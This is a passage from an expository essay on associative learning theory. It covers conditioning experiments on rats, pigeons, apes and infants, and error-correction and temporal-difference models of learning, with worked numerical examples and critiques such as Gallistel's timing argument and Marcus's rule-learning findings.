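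The 1966 experiment also had no control groups, a serious weakness that textbooks rarely mention. Illness might make a rat wary of every taste for a while, and shock might make it wary of every sight and sound, even if the rat has not learned to associate a cue with either. Domjan and Van Miller found that this does happen, but that it wears off within minutes of a shock and within hours of an illness. They then gave each conditioned rat both a shock and an illness, a day apart, with only one of the two following the cue. After a single pairing and a wait of several days, the rats almost completely avoided a light paired with shock or a taste paired with illness, but showed no sign of having learned to associate light with illness or taste with shock. The effect is therefore well established, even though Domjan counts fewer than a dozen studies that used the full design.

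This result refutes the strict version of domain-generality. It is weaker evidence about how much is innate, because one learning rule with a short list of innate learning rates would produce the same behavior. The bias is probably not absolute, since rats can learn to avoid a taste paired with shock under quite different conditions.

### Why pairing is not enough

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, studied rats that had learned to press a bar for food. He turned on a noise or a light for three minutes and ended it with a brief shock. A rat that expects a shock stops pressing, so Kamin divided the number of presses during the cue by the total during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the cue made no difference, and 0 means the rat stopped completely. The table gives the median ratio the first time the rats saw the light alone.

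| Training before the test | Response to the light |
|---|---|
| Noise and light together, 8 trials | 0.05 |
| Noise alone, 24 trials | 0.44 |
| Noise alone, 16 trials, then noise and light together, 8 trials | 0.45 |
| The same, but with a stronger shock once the light was added | 0.14 |
| Noise alone, 8 trials, then noise and light together, 8 trials, with the stronger shock throughout | 0.36 |

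Eight pairings of the light with shock made naive rats afraid of the light. If rats had already learned to associate the noise with shock, the same eight pairings left them no more afraid of the light than rats that had never encountered it. This effect is called blocking, and Kamin also found it when he trained the light first and added the noise later.

The error-correction rule explains blocking because cues presented together share one error. Suppose a light has been paired with a shock ten times, with a = 0.3 and λ = 1. Its strength is now 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 0.97. When a tone joins the light, the error is only 0.03, so the tone gains less than 0.01 on the first trial. The light takes half of the remaining error, so the tone's strength never exceeds about 0.014, compared with the 0.5 it would approach if both cues were new. If a stronger shock raises λ to 2 when the tone arrives, the error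 rises to 1.03. The tone then gains 0.31 on the first trial and eventually reaches about 0.51, which fits the weaker blocking in the fourth row of the table.

Kamin had expected to find that the noise held the rats' attention so completely that they didn't notice the light. But of 153 rats that met the light for the first time alongside a familiar noise, 106 pressed more than they had on the previous trial and only 17 pressed less, so most of them had noticed it. He concluded that an animal learns from a shock only if the shock surprises it. He also called blocking robust and easy to reproduce, which now looks too confident. In 2016 Elisa Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to find it with procedures very close to the published ones. Blocking clearly occurs in some conditions, but nobody has fully worked out which.

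In *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, Rescorla (1968) tested whether rats learn by counting how often a cue (the conditioned stimulus, or CS) and a shock occur together. One group heard 12 two-minute tones a day and received 12 shocks at random moments, some during the tones and some between them. Another group had the same schedule without the shocks between tones. Both groups had the same number of tone-shock pairings on average, but only the second came to fear the tone.

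In a larger experiment with 80 rats, Rescorla varied the probability of a shock in each two-minute period, with and without the tone. Rats with a probability of 0.4 in both conditions received about 24 shocks during the tones over five days. Rats with a probability of 0.1 during the tone and zero at other times received about six, yet feared the tone considerably more. The error-correction rule gives this result if the room again counts as a cue, because the room accounts for all the shocks when they are equally likely with and without the tone. When shocks come only without the tone, the tone's strength becomes negative and it signals safety, as Rescorla had already found in dogs.

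Rescorla and Wagner knew about these results when they wrote their equation, so its success with them is fairly weak evidence. A better test is a prediction that would seem absurd without the equation. If a light and a tone are trained separately until each has a strength of 1, then presented together with the usual single shock, the animal expects 2 and gets 1. The error is −1, so both cues should lose strength even though the shocks continue. Later experiments with rats found this loss. But the equation also predicts that repeatedly meeting a cue without consequences should not affect later learning, because the error on those trials is zero. In fact, animals are slower to learn about such a cue.

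### How errors travel back in time

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a trial as a single event and ignores the order of what happens within it. This is a severe limitation, because most useful behaviour is rewarded only after several steps. A rat that has to make five correct turns to reach food is rewarded only after the fifth.

Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, add an old idea from behaviourism, conditioned reinforcement, meaning that something which predicts a reward becomes rewarding in itself. Dog trainers rely on it when they pair a click with food and then use the click as the reward. Mathematical theories of animal learning in the 1970s and 1980s mostly left it out, but AI researchers developed a close relative, temporal-difference learning. Its error is

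reward now + value of the next state − value of the present state

and the value of the present state changes by a times this error. The learner doesn't have to wait for the food to find out that it was wrong. It only has to notice that its prospects have improved or worsened since the last step.

Suppose a light comes on, then a tone sounds, then a click, and then food worth 1 arrives. All three signals start with a value of 0, and the learning rate a is 0.5. On the first trial, only the click gains value, rising to 0.5, because it comes right before the food. On the second trial, the tone is followed by a click worth 0.5, so the tone rises to 0.25. On the third trial, the light is followed by a tone worth 0.25, so the light starts to rise too.

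| After trial | Light | Tone | Click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

By the tenth trial the light predicts the food nearly as well as the click does. Most versions of the method also multiply the value of the next state by a number slightly below 1, so distant rewards count for less.

The same arithmetic explains second-order conditioning. Pavlov trained dogs to salivate to one signal, then paired a new signal with it, without food, and the dogs began to salivate to the new signal. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that the new signal should lose strength, because food was expected and didn't come, which makes the error negative. In temporal-difference learning, the old signal's value takes the place of the missing food, so the new signal gains value. The gain is temporary because the old signal loses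 value as long as no food follows it.

Enquist and colleagues model how animals learn actions with two equations, one for the value of each behaviour in each situation and one for the value of the situation itself. Under this model, an animal learns the last step of a sequence first and works backwards. They point out that this is closely related to dynamic programming, a mathematical method of finding the best course of action. Dynamic programming requires complete knowledge of the environment, while the learner needs only its own experience and the ability to tell situations apart. Temporal-difference learning later became important in neuroscience because the activity of some dopamine cells resembles its prediction error.

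Learning over long delays is still hard to explain. Rats can link a taste to an illness that begins hours later, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a delay of 12 hours. Temporal-difference learning can bridge such a gap if the animal passes through a recognisable chain of states, or if a memory of the taste persists. Another suggestion is that rats associate illness so selectively with taste that nothing they see or hear in the meantime can compete. But the one-day-old pups that Domjan and his colleagues tested already had this selective bias, and they learned the taste aversion only if the injection that made them ill came immediately. A delay of 30 minutes was too long. Selectivity is therefore not enough, and older rats must also have a memory that keeps the taste available.

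### Sudden learning

All these rules predict that learning is gradual. Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam objected in 2004 that individual animals usually don't learn that way. They respond very little for some number of trials, and then within a few trials they respond about as much as they ever will. The smooth curve in textbooks comes from averaging over animals whose responding rose abruptly at different times.

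The objection is a good one, because averaging over animals that learn abruptly can produce exactly the curve the theory predicts. Suppose each animal switches from never responding to always responding, and on each trial three in ten of those that have not yet switched do so. The proportion responding is 30 per cent after one trial, 51 per cent after two and 66 per cent after three. The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives the same numbers for a single animal that learns gradually, with a = 0.3.

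Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, analysed each rat's responses separately. He gave 23 rats 360 trials each, in which a 30-second light or sound ended with a food pellet, and counted how often each rat put its head into the food tray. He then fitted a curve to the data from each of the 22 rats he could analyse, using a type of curve flexible enough to show either a sudden step or a slow climb. On average the rats reached a tenth of their final response rate at about trial 24, but one took 113 trials. The rise after that was fairly slow, with a typical rat taking 75 trials to go from 10 to 90 per cent.

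Harris also found that the standard error-correction curve fitted equally well once he added a threshold below which a rat doesn't respond. With a threshold, a rat can seem to start learning suddenly when its expectations have been growing all along. The fits are loose, however, because the rats behaved so erratically, and the flexible curve explained only about 30 per cent of the variation from trial to trial. Two other researchers, using the same kind of task, aligned their rats' records at the point of greatest change and did find an abrupt jump, whereas a study of blinking in rabbits found continuous growth. Learning seems to be sudden in some tasks and only to look sudden in others. Even where it is sudden, this is weaker evidence against the associative account than it first appears, since an error-correcting learner whose learning rate, a, is close to 1 also learns in a trial or two.

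### Learning about time

Gallistel's argument about time is harder to answer. Suppose a pigeon's key lights up for 10 seconds before each delivery of food, and food comes once a minute on average. If both intervals are doubled, to 20 seconds and two minutes, the bird needs about the same number of pairings before it starts to peck the key. The ratio, here 6 to 1, matters much more than either interval alone. Stretching only the gap between trials raises the ratio, and the bird then learns from fewer pairings.

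Associative learning can explain part of this. A longer wait without food weakens the link between the room and food, which leaves more for the key to predict. It is much less clear why doubling every duration makes so little difference, because a learner that corrected a fixed fraction of its error every second would make twice as many corrections per pairing.

Gallistel and John Gibbon proposed in 2000 that the bird estimates how often food comes while the key is lit and how often it comes overall. With the original timings, these rates are six times a minute and once a minute. The bird pecks when it has enough evidence and the ratio of the first rate to the second is high enough. On this account, an animal stores durations and counts, and divides one by the other. Balsam, Drew and Gallistel, in *Time and Associative Learning*, argue that animals learn the timing of events very quickly,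 before they show any conditioned behaviour, and that this knowledge determines how soon and how strongly they respond. They add that nobody has rigorously defined what counts as close enough in time for two events to become associated.

The strength of a link can't store the same information, because different histories can produce the same strength. With a = 0.3, two pairings with food raise a cue's strength to 0.51. Hundreds of trials in which food follows the cue 51 per cent of the time also leave it near 0.51. The strength alone therefore doesn't determine how many trials there were or how long they lasted. If an animal's behaviour depends on those quantities, the animal must have stored them somewhere else.

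Gallistel (2000) argues more broadly that biologists should find a general-purpose learning mechanism as strange as a general-purpose sense organ. An eye and an ear have different structures because light and sound pose different problems, and he argues that the mechanisms animals use to find their way and keep track of time differ for the same reason. His view is close to that of Carruthers, who defends evolved modules.

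However, the evidence for ratios is stronger than the evidence for Gallistel and Gibbon's explanation of them. *Acquisition and Extinction in Autoshaping* concludes that their model has the right general form but that its detailed predictions differ substantially from the data, and it proposes another statistical model of the birds' learning. An associative network can also track time if different units switch on at different moments after a cue, each with its own link to food. Such a network could learn that food comes after 10 seconds without storing the number 10. Explaining why the ratio matters would still require another mechanism, such as units whose timing stretches with the interval.

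### Repair or replacement

Associationists have dealt with most of the other difficulties by adding to the theory, for example by including attention. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals learn to attend to the cues that best predict important events. This can make learning look sudden, since a rat improves quickly once it attends to the right cue. Pearce and Hall (1980) took nearly the opposite view, that a cue gets more attention when its consequences have recently been surprising and less when they are well understood. Their theory fits Kamin's finding that, in blocking, rats did learn a little about the added light, but only on the first trial with both cues. On their account, the rats then stopped attending to the light because the shock had not been a surprise. But later experimenters found blocking after a single trial with both cues, which favours the shared-error explanation.

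Other additions include response thresholds, negative links, values carried back from later states, separate learning rates for taste and sound, and Pearce's configural cues, which let a combination of stimuli act as a single unit. These give more to object to for critics such as Gallistel, who thought error correction already went too far. Hume and Pavlov described a mind that copied the regularities of its surroundings without adding any structure, and each of these additions brings in some. A theory with so many options also risks being able to fit any result. For example, attention can go to good predictors or to bad ones, depending on the experiment.

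In her 2012 defence of associative learning, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes warned against preferring associative explanations just because they seem simpler. She also objected to researchers who ignore them whenever an animal does something clever. She argued that associative explanations and their alternatives both need enough detail to make different predictions that experiments can test.

By that standard, adding error correction was justified, because it predicted that a cue could lose strength while the rewards continued. Taste aversion shows that animals have innate preferences about what goes with what. These preferences affect how fast links form, but the animal still learns by forming links. Stored durations would be a more fundamental change. If an animal remembers that the key was lit for 10 seconds and divides the time between meals by that duration, it has learned a quantity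 it can use in calculations, and a link between the key and food is at most a by-product.

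## Simulated learners on tests of animal intelligence

Most conditioning experiments measure one response to one or two cues. Apes that save a tool for the next day, or chimpanzees that crack nuts with stones, seem to be doing something quite different, and many researchers credit them with planning or an understanding of causes. Computer simulations can test whether the behaviour requires either. If a program that learns only by adjusting associations is given the animals' training and comes to make the same choices, those choices alone are not evidence of anything more than associative learning.

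### Two memories

Enquist and colleagues supplied the model behind most of this work. One memory, v, holds the value of a particular action in a particular situation, such as striking when a nut lies on a stone. The other, w, holds the value of the situation itself. Each situation also has an innate value, u, which is high for food in the mouth and negative for pain. After each action, both memories move towards the total value of the situation that followed, written with a dash:

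Δv = a(u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = a(u′ + w′ − w)

Suppose a is 0.5, a nut kernel is worth 10, and everything else starts at 0. A young chimpanzee steals an open nut from its mother and eats it. The value of eating and the value of an open nut both rise to 5. Later, the chimpanzee is holding a stone over a nut and happens to strike it open. An open nut has no innate value, but its learned value of 5 raises the value of striking to 2.5. The value of the situation, a stone in hand and a nut in place, also rises to 2.5. The next time, the chimpanzee throws the stone away and gets nothing. The value of the situation drops to 1.25, but the value of striking stays at 2.5 because the chimpanzee didn't strike. Value spreads backwards from the food, as in temporal-difference learning.

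The simulated animal picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βv), where v is the action's value and β determines how strongly the animal favours the best option. In the nut-cracking simulation β is 5 and the animal has about 40 actions to choose from, so at first it picks each one 2.5 per cent of the time. It picks striking 24 per cent of the time once the value of striking is 0.5 above the rest, and 79 per cent once it is 1 above. Values that grow slowly can therefore make behaviour change abruptly. The simulated chimpanzee seemed to master nut cracking over about 100 attempts, after a long period of little visible progress.

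The main difficulty is finding the food for the first time. Nut cracking takes five actions (picking up the nut, placing it on an anvil, picking up a hammer stone, striking and eating), and an animal with 40 possible actions could perform about 100 million different five-action sequences. Cosmides and Tooby used this combinatorial explosion as an argument against general-purpose learning. Lind and Jon-And (2025) point out in *Sequences and animal intelligence* that even ten behaviours allow 1,000 chains of three and 10 billion chains of ten. If only one chain leads to food, no learning rule will help an animal that has to find the whole chain by luck.

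Enquist and colleagues' simulated chimpanzee needed about 1,500 attempts to learn to crack nuts, or four years at one attempt a day. Wild chimpanzees become proficient between the ages of three and a half and five. The simulated animal could learn the task because a mistake left it where it was in the sequence three times out of four, and because one time in a hundred it got an open nut without any work. Animal trainers use the same principle when they teach the last step of a trick first. An animal that always starts at the last step it hasn't yet mastered can learn a chain of ten steps, with ten options at each, in roughly 100 times as many trials as it needs to learn a single rewarded action.

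An experiment on black rats supports this account. Some of these rats live on pine seeds, which they reach by stripping the scales off a cone in order. Ran Aisner and Joseph Terkel found that rats given closed cones failed to learn the technique even after three months. Some succeeded if they started with partly opened cones, but only pups raised by skilled mothers learned it consistently, and they did so equally well with foster mothers. The pups ate seeds beside the mother, then stole her half-stripped cones, and so learned the last steps first.

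On this view, a skilled mother helps her young more by supplying half-finished work than by being a model to copy. In 2019, Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist extended the theory to social learning by treating other animals as stimuli like any other. Their simulated learners, given innate tendencies to respond to companions, developed several kinds of social learning, including simple forms of imitation.

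### Planning and other tests

In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught orangutans and bonobos to get food from an apparatus with a tool. They then blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose among the tool and three useless objects, and sent it out of the room. The ape returned after an hour, or after 14 hours in one experiment, and could use the tool if it had chosen it. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath gave ravens similar choices, with delays of up to 17 hours. The ravens could use a stone to work an apparatus or exchange a bottle cap for food. Both teams concluded that their animals planned for the future.

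Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, put 500 simulated animals through each procedure. Learned values last through the delay, so a raven can choose the bottle cap without picturing tomorrow's food if the cap itself has gained value. Lind gave the good food a value of 6 and a small, immediate treat a value of 2, with β, which controls exploration, set to 1. If training has raised the value of taking the cap to 5 and three useless objects stand at 0, the model picks the cap 93 per cent of the time and the treat 5 per cent. Without w, the learned value of stimuli, the cap never gains value, because taking it is not itself followed by food. The model then picks the treat 65 per cent of the time.

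The simulations matched most of the results. They reproduced the ravens' higher scores, which Lind traces to more training and to practice sessions in which the ravens learned that the other objects were useless. They also reproduced a dip in the ravens' performance and its recovery when the delay was removed. But they underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone, and they failed to match the result of the experiment that Mulcahy and Call had designed to rule out conditioning. There, two new apes got food on their return if they had brought the tool, without having to use it. They brought it on only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than the model predicted. Lind notes that a larger penalty for carrying the tool would reduce the gap. This experiment should have been the most informative, but with only two apes its result proves little either way.

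Kabadayi and Osvath define flexible planning as making decisions about a future that the animal can't currently perceive, in areas where it has no innate predisposition. Lind's model meets that definition even though it can't imagine anything, so meeting it doesn't show that an animal thinks ahead. He also points out that correct choices earned food throughout both studies, so the animals could keep learning during the tests. Withholding the food would show what they could already do when the tests began.

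Crows are a similar case. Liao and colleagues reported in 2022 that two crows could produce recursive patterns, in which one pair of symbols sits inside another as a clause sits inside a sentence. The crows had learned to peck brackets in the order {()}, and when they saw the brackets [()] in random places, they often pecked them in the nested order. Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot found a simpler explanation, which Lind and Jon-And endorse. The closing brackets always had a box around them, and the crows had learned not to start with boxed symbols, so they pecked the two opening brackets first. If the second was (, they pecked ) next because training had linked the two. They then pecked the remaining bracket because they had learned not to peck anything twice.

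Reproducing an animal's strange mistake is more impressive than reproducing its right answer, because many mechanisms can produce the right answer. In an experiment by Cronin, pigeons chose between a red light and a green one. Pecking red turned on a yellow light, then a blue one, then brought food. Pecking green turned on blue, then yellow, then brought nothing. The pigeons chose green about 90 per cent of the time. Blue often came just before food, so it gained value, and green was the quickest way to see blue. Enquist and colleagues' model makes the same mistake if it can't tell an early blue light from a late one. Cronin had suggested this explanation, and the simulation shows that it can produce the mistake.

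In *Can associative learning be the general process for intelligent behavior in non-human animals?*, Lind and Vinken (2021) ran a later version of the model on a selection of standard cognition tests. It solved them all, though one required an added short-term memory. They conclude that the hard part of animal intelligence lies more in senses, movement and the motivation to explore than in the learning rule.

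Brandon Turner and Edward Wasserman extended the case to categories in *The pigeon as a machine* (2023). Their pigeons sorted discs whose stripes differed in width and angle. On a graph of width against angle, the harder categories formed concentric rings, or rings cut into sections, which no simple verbal rule describes. The pigeons improved from about 55 per cent correct to 95 per cent on an easier task, and to 68 per cent on a harder one. A model that linked discs to responses, corrected its errors and generalised to similar discs learned much as the pigeons did. The model doesn't need rules, but it does need to respond to combinations of width and angle, because adding up separate strengths for each could not produce a ring.

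### What the simulations take for granted

Nearly all of these results are fits to experiments whose outcome was already known. Lind kept the same learning rates across his simulations, which limited his room for adjustment, but he had to guess some of the other values. For example, Kabadayi and Osvath hadn't reported how often the ravens handled the useless objects without reward, so he assumed five times. Enquist and colleagues also relied on an assumption to reproduce the behavior of a raccoon that trainers had taught to put a token in a box for food, but that later began to cling to the token. They gave "keep the token" a β of 3 and everything else a β of 1. This is plausible, since raccoons hold on to food, but the values would have been different for an animal with another habit.

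A more serious problem is how much the programmer specifies before learning starts. Lind's simulated apes had four possible actions: take the tool, use it, take a useless object, or do nothing. A learner that chooses at random from four actions has a 1 in 16 chance of taking the tool and then using it. With 40 actions, the chance is 1 in 1,600. The nut-cracking model has 40 actions, but one of them is "strike the nut with the hammer", and the model recognises "nut on anvil" as a distinct situation from the start. A real chimpanzee has to learn to aim the stone, and to learn that a nut on a flat rock and a nut on a root can be treated the same way.

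Enquist and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They leave out motor learning, and their main model assumes that the animal always knows which situation it is in. They also argue that genes *should* set many of the starting values, because an unguided learner would never find most of the useful chains. This is biologically reasonable, but it weakens the claim about generality. The simulations show that a simple rule can learn a chain once something else has divided the world into the right pieces, but not that the same rule could have found those pieces.

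### Monkeys that learn an order

Experiments on ordered lists pose a different problem, because monkeys seem to learn something that values can't represent. In *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques* (2013), Jensen, Altschul and colleagues taught monkeys lists of pictures in two ways. In one task, all the pictures appeared together, and the monkey got food only after touching them in the right order. In the other, two pictures appeared, and the monkey got food for choosing the one that came earlier in the list. Monkeys that had learned a list in one task did better with it in the other from the start.

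If the monkeys had learned only the value of each picture, the transfer should have hurt their performance. In the touching task, the last picture comes just before the food and so should be worth most. A monkey that picked the more valuable of two pictures would then pick the later one, which is the wrong answer in the pairs task.

The pairs task alone is easier to explain. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E, the usual training can leave the learned values in the same order as the list, and an animal that has never seen B with D will choose B without reasoning. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017), in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, set out to break this match between value and list order. Before teaching the list ABCDEFG, they gave a block of trials with only F and G, so that F earned many rewards. With a learning rate of 0.3, ten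 rewards bring F to 0.97 while E is still at 0, so a learner that goes by value should keep wrongly choosing F over E. The macaques learned the whole list without trouble, but the humans briefly favoured F. The humans were new to the task, while the monkeys had learned over many sessions to expect that an unfamiliar picture would beat F. The monkeys had therefore learned something about this type of problem that applied to pictures they had never seen.

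Macaques can also rearrange a learned order. Wen, Neumann and colleagues (2025) trained them to choose five objects in a fixed order and changed the background when the order changed (*Non-human primates can flexibly learn serial sequences and reorder context-dependent object sequences*). *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* found that chimpanzees that had learned to touch neighbouring numerals in order could also order non-neighbouring ones.

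An associationist can reply that a monkey links each picture to a position, such as "near the start", and uses the positions in both tasks. This fits another of Jensen and colleagues' results, that monkeys found pairs easier the further apart the two pictures were in the list. The links are still ordinary associations, but the two-memory model now also needs a ready-made line of positions to link the pictures to, and nobody in this debate has explained how reward alone would create one.

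### Fading traces

Animals perform much worse when they have to remember the order of lights or sounds that come and go than when they respond to pictures that stay on a screen. Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017), in *Memory for stimulus sequences*, collected 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. Rats can learn to tell two single stimuli apart in 10 to 50 trials, but can need thousands to tell two sequences apart. In one experiment, pigeons had to respond to the sequence AB and ignore AA, BA and BB. They took 1,000 trials per sequence to reach 85 per cent correct, while people given the same task got over 95 per cent right within 25 trials per sequence.

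Ghirlanda and colleagues propose that an animal responds to the remaining traces of earlier stimuli, without storing their order. Each trace grows towards 1 while its stimulus is present and fades towards 0 afterwards. Suppose each stimulus lasts a second, its trace rises halfway to 1 in that time, and the trace loses 60 per cent of its strength in each second without the stimulus.

| Sequence | Trace of A at the end | Trace of B at the end | Distance from AB |
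|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.20 | 0.50 | – |
| BB | 0 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| BA | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| AA | 0.75 | 0 | 0.74 |

Sequences that are closer together should be harder to tell apart. AB should therefore be hardest to distinguish from BB and easiest to distinguish from AA, and pigeons and dogs show this pattern. A one-second delay before the response shrinks all the distances by 60 per cent, which fits the finding that animals perform worse after delays.

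The model's average error across 68 data sets was 5.9 percentage points, but Ghirlanda and colleagues fitted the rates of growth and fading separately for each experiment, which makes the result less impressive. Still, some of the results are hard to explain any other way. Pigeons did much worse when the first stimulus lasted eight times as long as the second. This difference in length makes the stimuli's traces more alike, but it shouldn't affect an animal that knows which came first.

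The clearest example comes from zebra finches, which Caroline van Heijningen and colleagues trained to respond to the sound patterns ABA and BAB but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. A bird that had learned the rule "first and last are the same" should also respond to ABBA and BAAB. The finches mostly ignored those and responded to ABAB and BABA, which break the rule. Lind and Jon-And point out that memory traces predict this result, because the first sound has faded or been overwritten by the end of the sequence. What remains of ABBA is close to BBA, which the birds had learned to ignore, and what remains of ABAB is close to BAB, which they had learned to respond to.

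The 2017 review did not include apes. Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023), in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, gave four bonobos the AB task with blue and yellow screens. After an average of 2,370 trials the bonobos were still near 50 per cent, while five students reached about 80 per cent in 22 trials. The bonobos' result is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had about 1,200 trials with AB but only about 400 with each of the other sequences, far fewer than the pigeons needed. One bonobo, Kanzi, also scored 61 to 63 per cent on all four sequences over the whole experiment, well above chance for so many trials. Even so, the students learned far faster than the bonobos. A direct test also failed to support the trace model, because the bonobos' choices didn't depend measurably on how long each colour had been shown.

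In *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025) suspected that animals did badly because the sequences meant nothing to them. In their task, an experimenter dropped two items into a tube. If a ball of paper went in first and a treat second, turning the tube over released the treat, so the order had a visible purpose. People did better with this version than with an arbitrary one, and one of 13 chimpanzees succeeded after 324 trials. Reindl and colleagues conclude that arbitrary tasks account for part of the gap between humans and other animals.

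Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) reply in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, stressing that the animals still did badly. None of the 47 monkeys got past training, and no chimpanzee succeeded within the planned 300 trials. They seem right that the gap remains, but one slow success doesn't show whether animals rely on fading traces or have a poor memory for order. They propose a better test, which compares AB with A, with BA and with B. An animal that relies on traces should find these comparisons increasingly hard in that order, while one that remembers sequences should find them about equally easy.

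### What humans added

Lind and Jon-And think that an exact memory for sequences was a decisive human addition. Recipes, melodies and arithmetic need it, and so does language, since "killer whale" and "whale killer" contain the same words. The amount of learning it requires would explain why other animals lack it. An animal that can recognise 100 stimuli has a million possible sequences of three to learn about, and most of what it learns about one will not apply to the next. A fading memory trace requires less learning because similar sequences leave similar traces. *Sequence representation as an early step in the evolution of language* places the change to exact memory near the beginning of that evolution. The macaques are evidence against any broader version of the idea, since they clearly learn some kinds of order.

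Another possibility, raised in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*, is that other animals also store short sequences as chunks, and that humans learn these sequences much faster only because their chunking process has different settings.

Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi (2024) take this idea furthest. They argue that humans have more capacity to process information and share it among memory, attention and learning, and that this difference in degree produces what look like differences in kind. For example, a learner that remembers only the two most recent sounds can't check whether the first and last of four match, however well it learns, but one that remembers the last four can. This account suits associationists best because it needs no new kind of learning. But differences in capacity should also show up between other species. Ghirlanda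 and colleagues found no reliable difference between species in how fast they learned sequences, and the bonobos showed no sign of an advantage over pigeons. However, the comparisons covered few species and the tasks varied a lot, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in *Darwin's mistake* (2008) for a sharper break. They claimed that many animals notice relations between things, but only humans reason about relations between relations. A child can see that two apples go with two shoes, because the things in each pair are of the same kind, and that an apple and a shoe go with a cup and a key, because the things in each pair are different. Some animals pass versions of this test, but Penn and colleagues reply that a display of identical objects looks less varied, and an animal can match displays on that basis. They hold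 that human minds come close to a symbol system in this respect, with roles that stay the same whatever fills them. If that ability is innate, it is a serious problem for associationism. But people might also acquire it from language and culture, and studies of adults who have had years of both can't show which is true.

Euan Macphail, a British psychologist, attributed humans' greater intelligence entirely to language. In the 1980s he argued that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intelligence among nonhuman vertebrates, from fish to chimpanzees. A species might fail a test because it sees the stimuli poorly, has little interest in the reward or lacks suitable limbs for the task, and experimenters had seldom ruled out all of these explanations. The list experiments partly support his view. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* notes that pigeons and monkeys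 can both reach the same high standard at touching five items in sequence. But when early experimenters then showed them two of the items at a time, monkeys did well on every pair, while pigeons had trouble with pairs from the middle of the list.

Language would help in the sequence experiments, because a student can tell herself "left only for blue, then orange" and then always answer correctly. Ghirlanda and colleagues consider this explanation circular, since a learner that can't keep words in order can't learn a language. They accept that the two abilities may strengthen each other as a child grows. Children who don't yet talk are therefore the most useful people to test. If they learn AB as slowly as pigeons do, that would strongly support Macphail's explanation, but language can't be the reason if they learn it in 20 trials.

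## Experiments on infants, children and adults

Babies can't say what they have learned, so most studies of them measure how long they look or listen. Babies usually lose interest in what they already know. If they attend longer to one pattern than to another, they have probably noticed a difference. Much of what psychologists believe about the first year of life rests on this method, which has turned out to be less reliable than they hoped.

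### Words and patterns in speech

Fluent speech has few pauses between words, so a baby has to discover where each word ends. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether infants could do this from statistics alone. They played infants two minutes of synthetic speech made up of four invented words, including *bidaku* and *padoti*, in random order without pauses or changes of stress. Each word occurred about 45 times in the 180-word stream. *Da* followed *bi* every time, which gives a transitional probability (the chance that one syllable follows another) of 45/45, or 1. Any of the three other words could follow *bidaku*, so *pa* followed *ku* only about 15 times in 45, or 0.33. A learner that notices these drops in probability can tell where the words end.

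In a second experiment with similar words, infants listened for an average of 7.6 seconds to strings that straddled a word boundary, the equivalent of *kupado*, and 6.8 seconds to real words. The straddling strings had also occurred less often than the words, about 15 times against 45, so the infants might only have noticed which strings were common. In *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, Aslin, Saffran and Newport (1998) made some words twice as common as others, so that a rare word and a straddling string occurred equally often. Infants still told the two apart, which ruled out frequency as the explanation.

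An error-correcting learner that treats each syllable as a cue for the next would do the same. Its link from *bi* to *da* approaches 1, its link from *ku* to *pa* stays around 0.33, and its prediction error rises sharply at every boundary. Aslin (2017), in *Statistical learning*, stresses that the infants needed no instruction, reinforcement or feedback, and he counts dozens of confirmations in other senses, subjects and species. Kirkham, Slemmer and Johnson (2002) found similar learning in infants as young as two months, using sequences of coloured shapes. The ability therefore looks domain-general, but it can't be what makes humans special, because rats and tamarin monkeys can also pick up statistics from speech and never learn to talk.

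*Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues, 1999) reported that infants can recognize a pattern in new syllables, which transitional probabilities can't explain. The infants heard two minutes of three-syllable strings in one pattern, either ABA (*ga ti ga*) or ABB (*ga ti ti*). They were then tested on strings made only of new syllables, such as *wo fe wo* and *wo fe fe*, and 15 of the 16 infants listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern. A learner that links particular syllables would have no expectation about *wo* or *fe*. Marcus concluded that infants learn algebraic rules, in which A and B are variables that any syllable can fill, and that the simple networks of the time could not do this.

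Associationists replied within months. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman first trained a network to report whether each syllable matched the one before, then trained it on the patterns. The network then distinguished the patterns in new syllables. The table shows why the first round of training helps.

| Pattern | Second matches first | Third matches second | Third matches first |
|---|---|---|---|
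| AAB | yes | no | no |
| ABB | no | yes | no |
| ABA | no | no | yes |

A learner that has "matches" and "doesn't match" as cues can tell the patterns apart using ordinary associative links, whatever the syllables are. Marcus objected that the programmers had built in the rule by telling the network which syllables matched. He was right that the network didn't discover sameness for itself, but a repetition detector is much less to build in than a symbol system, and it would work equally well for tones, faces or footsteps.

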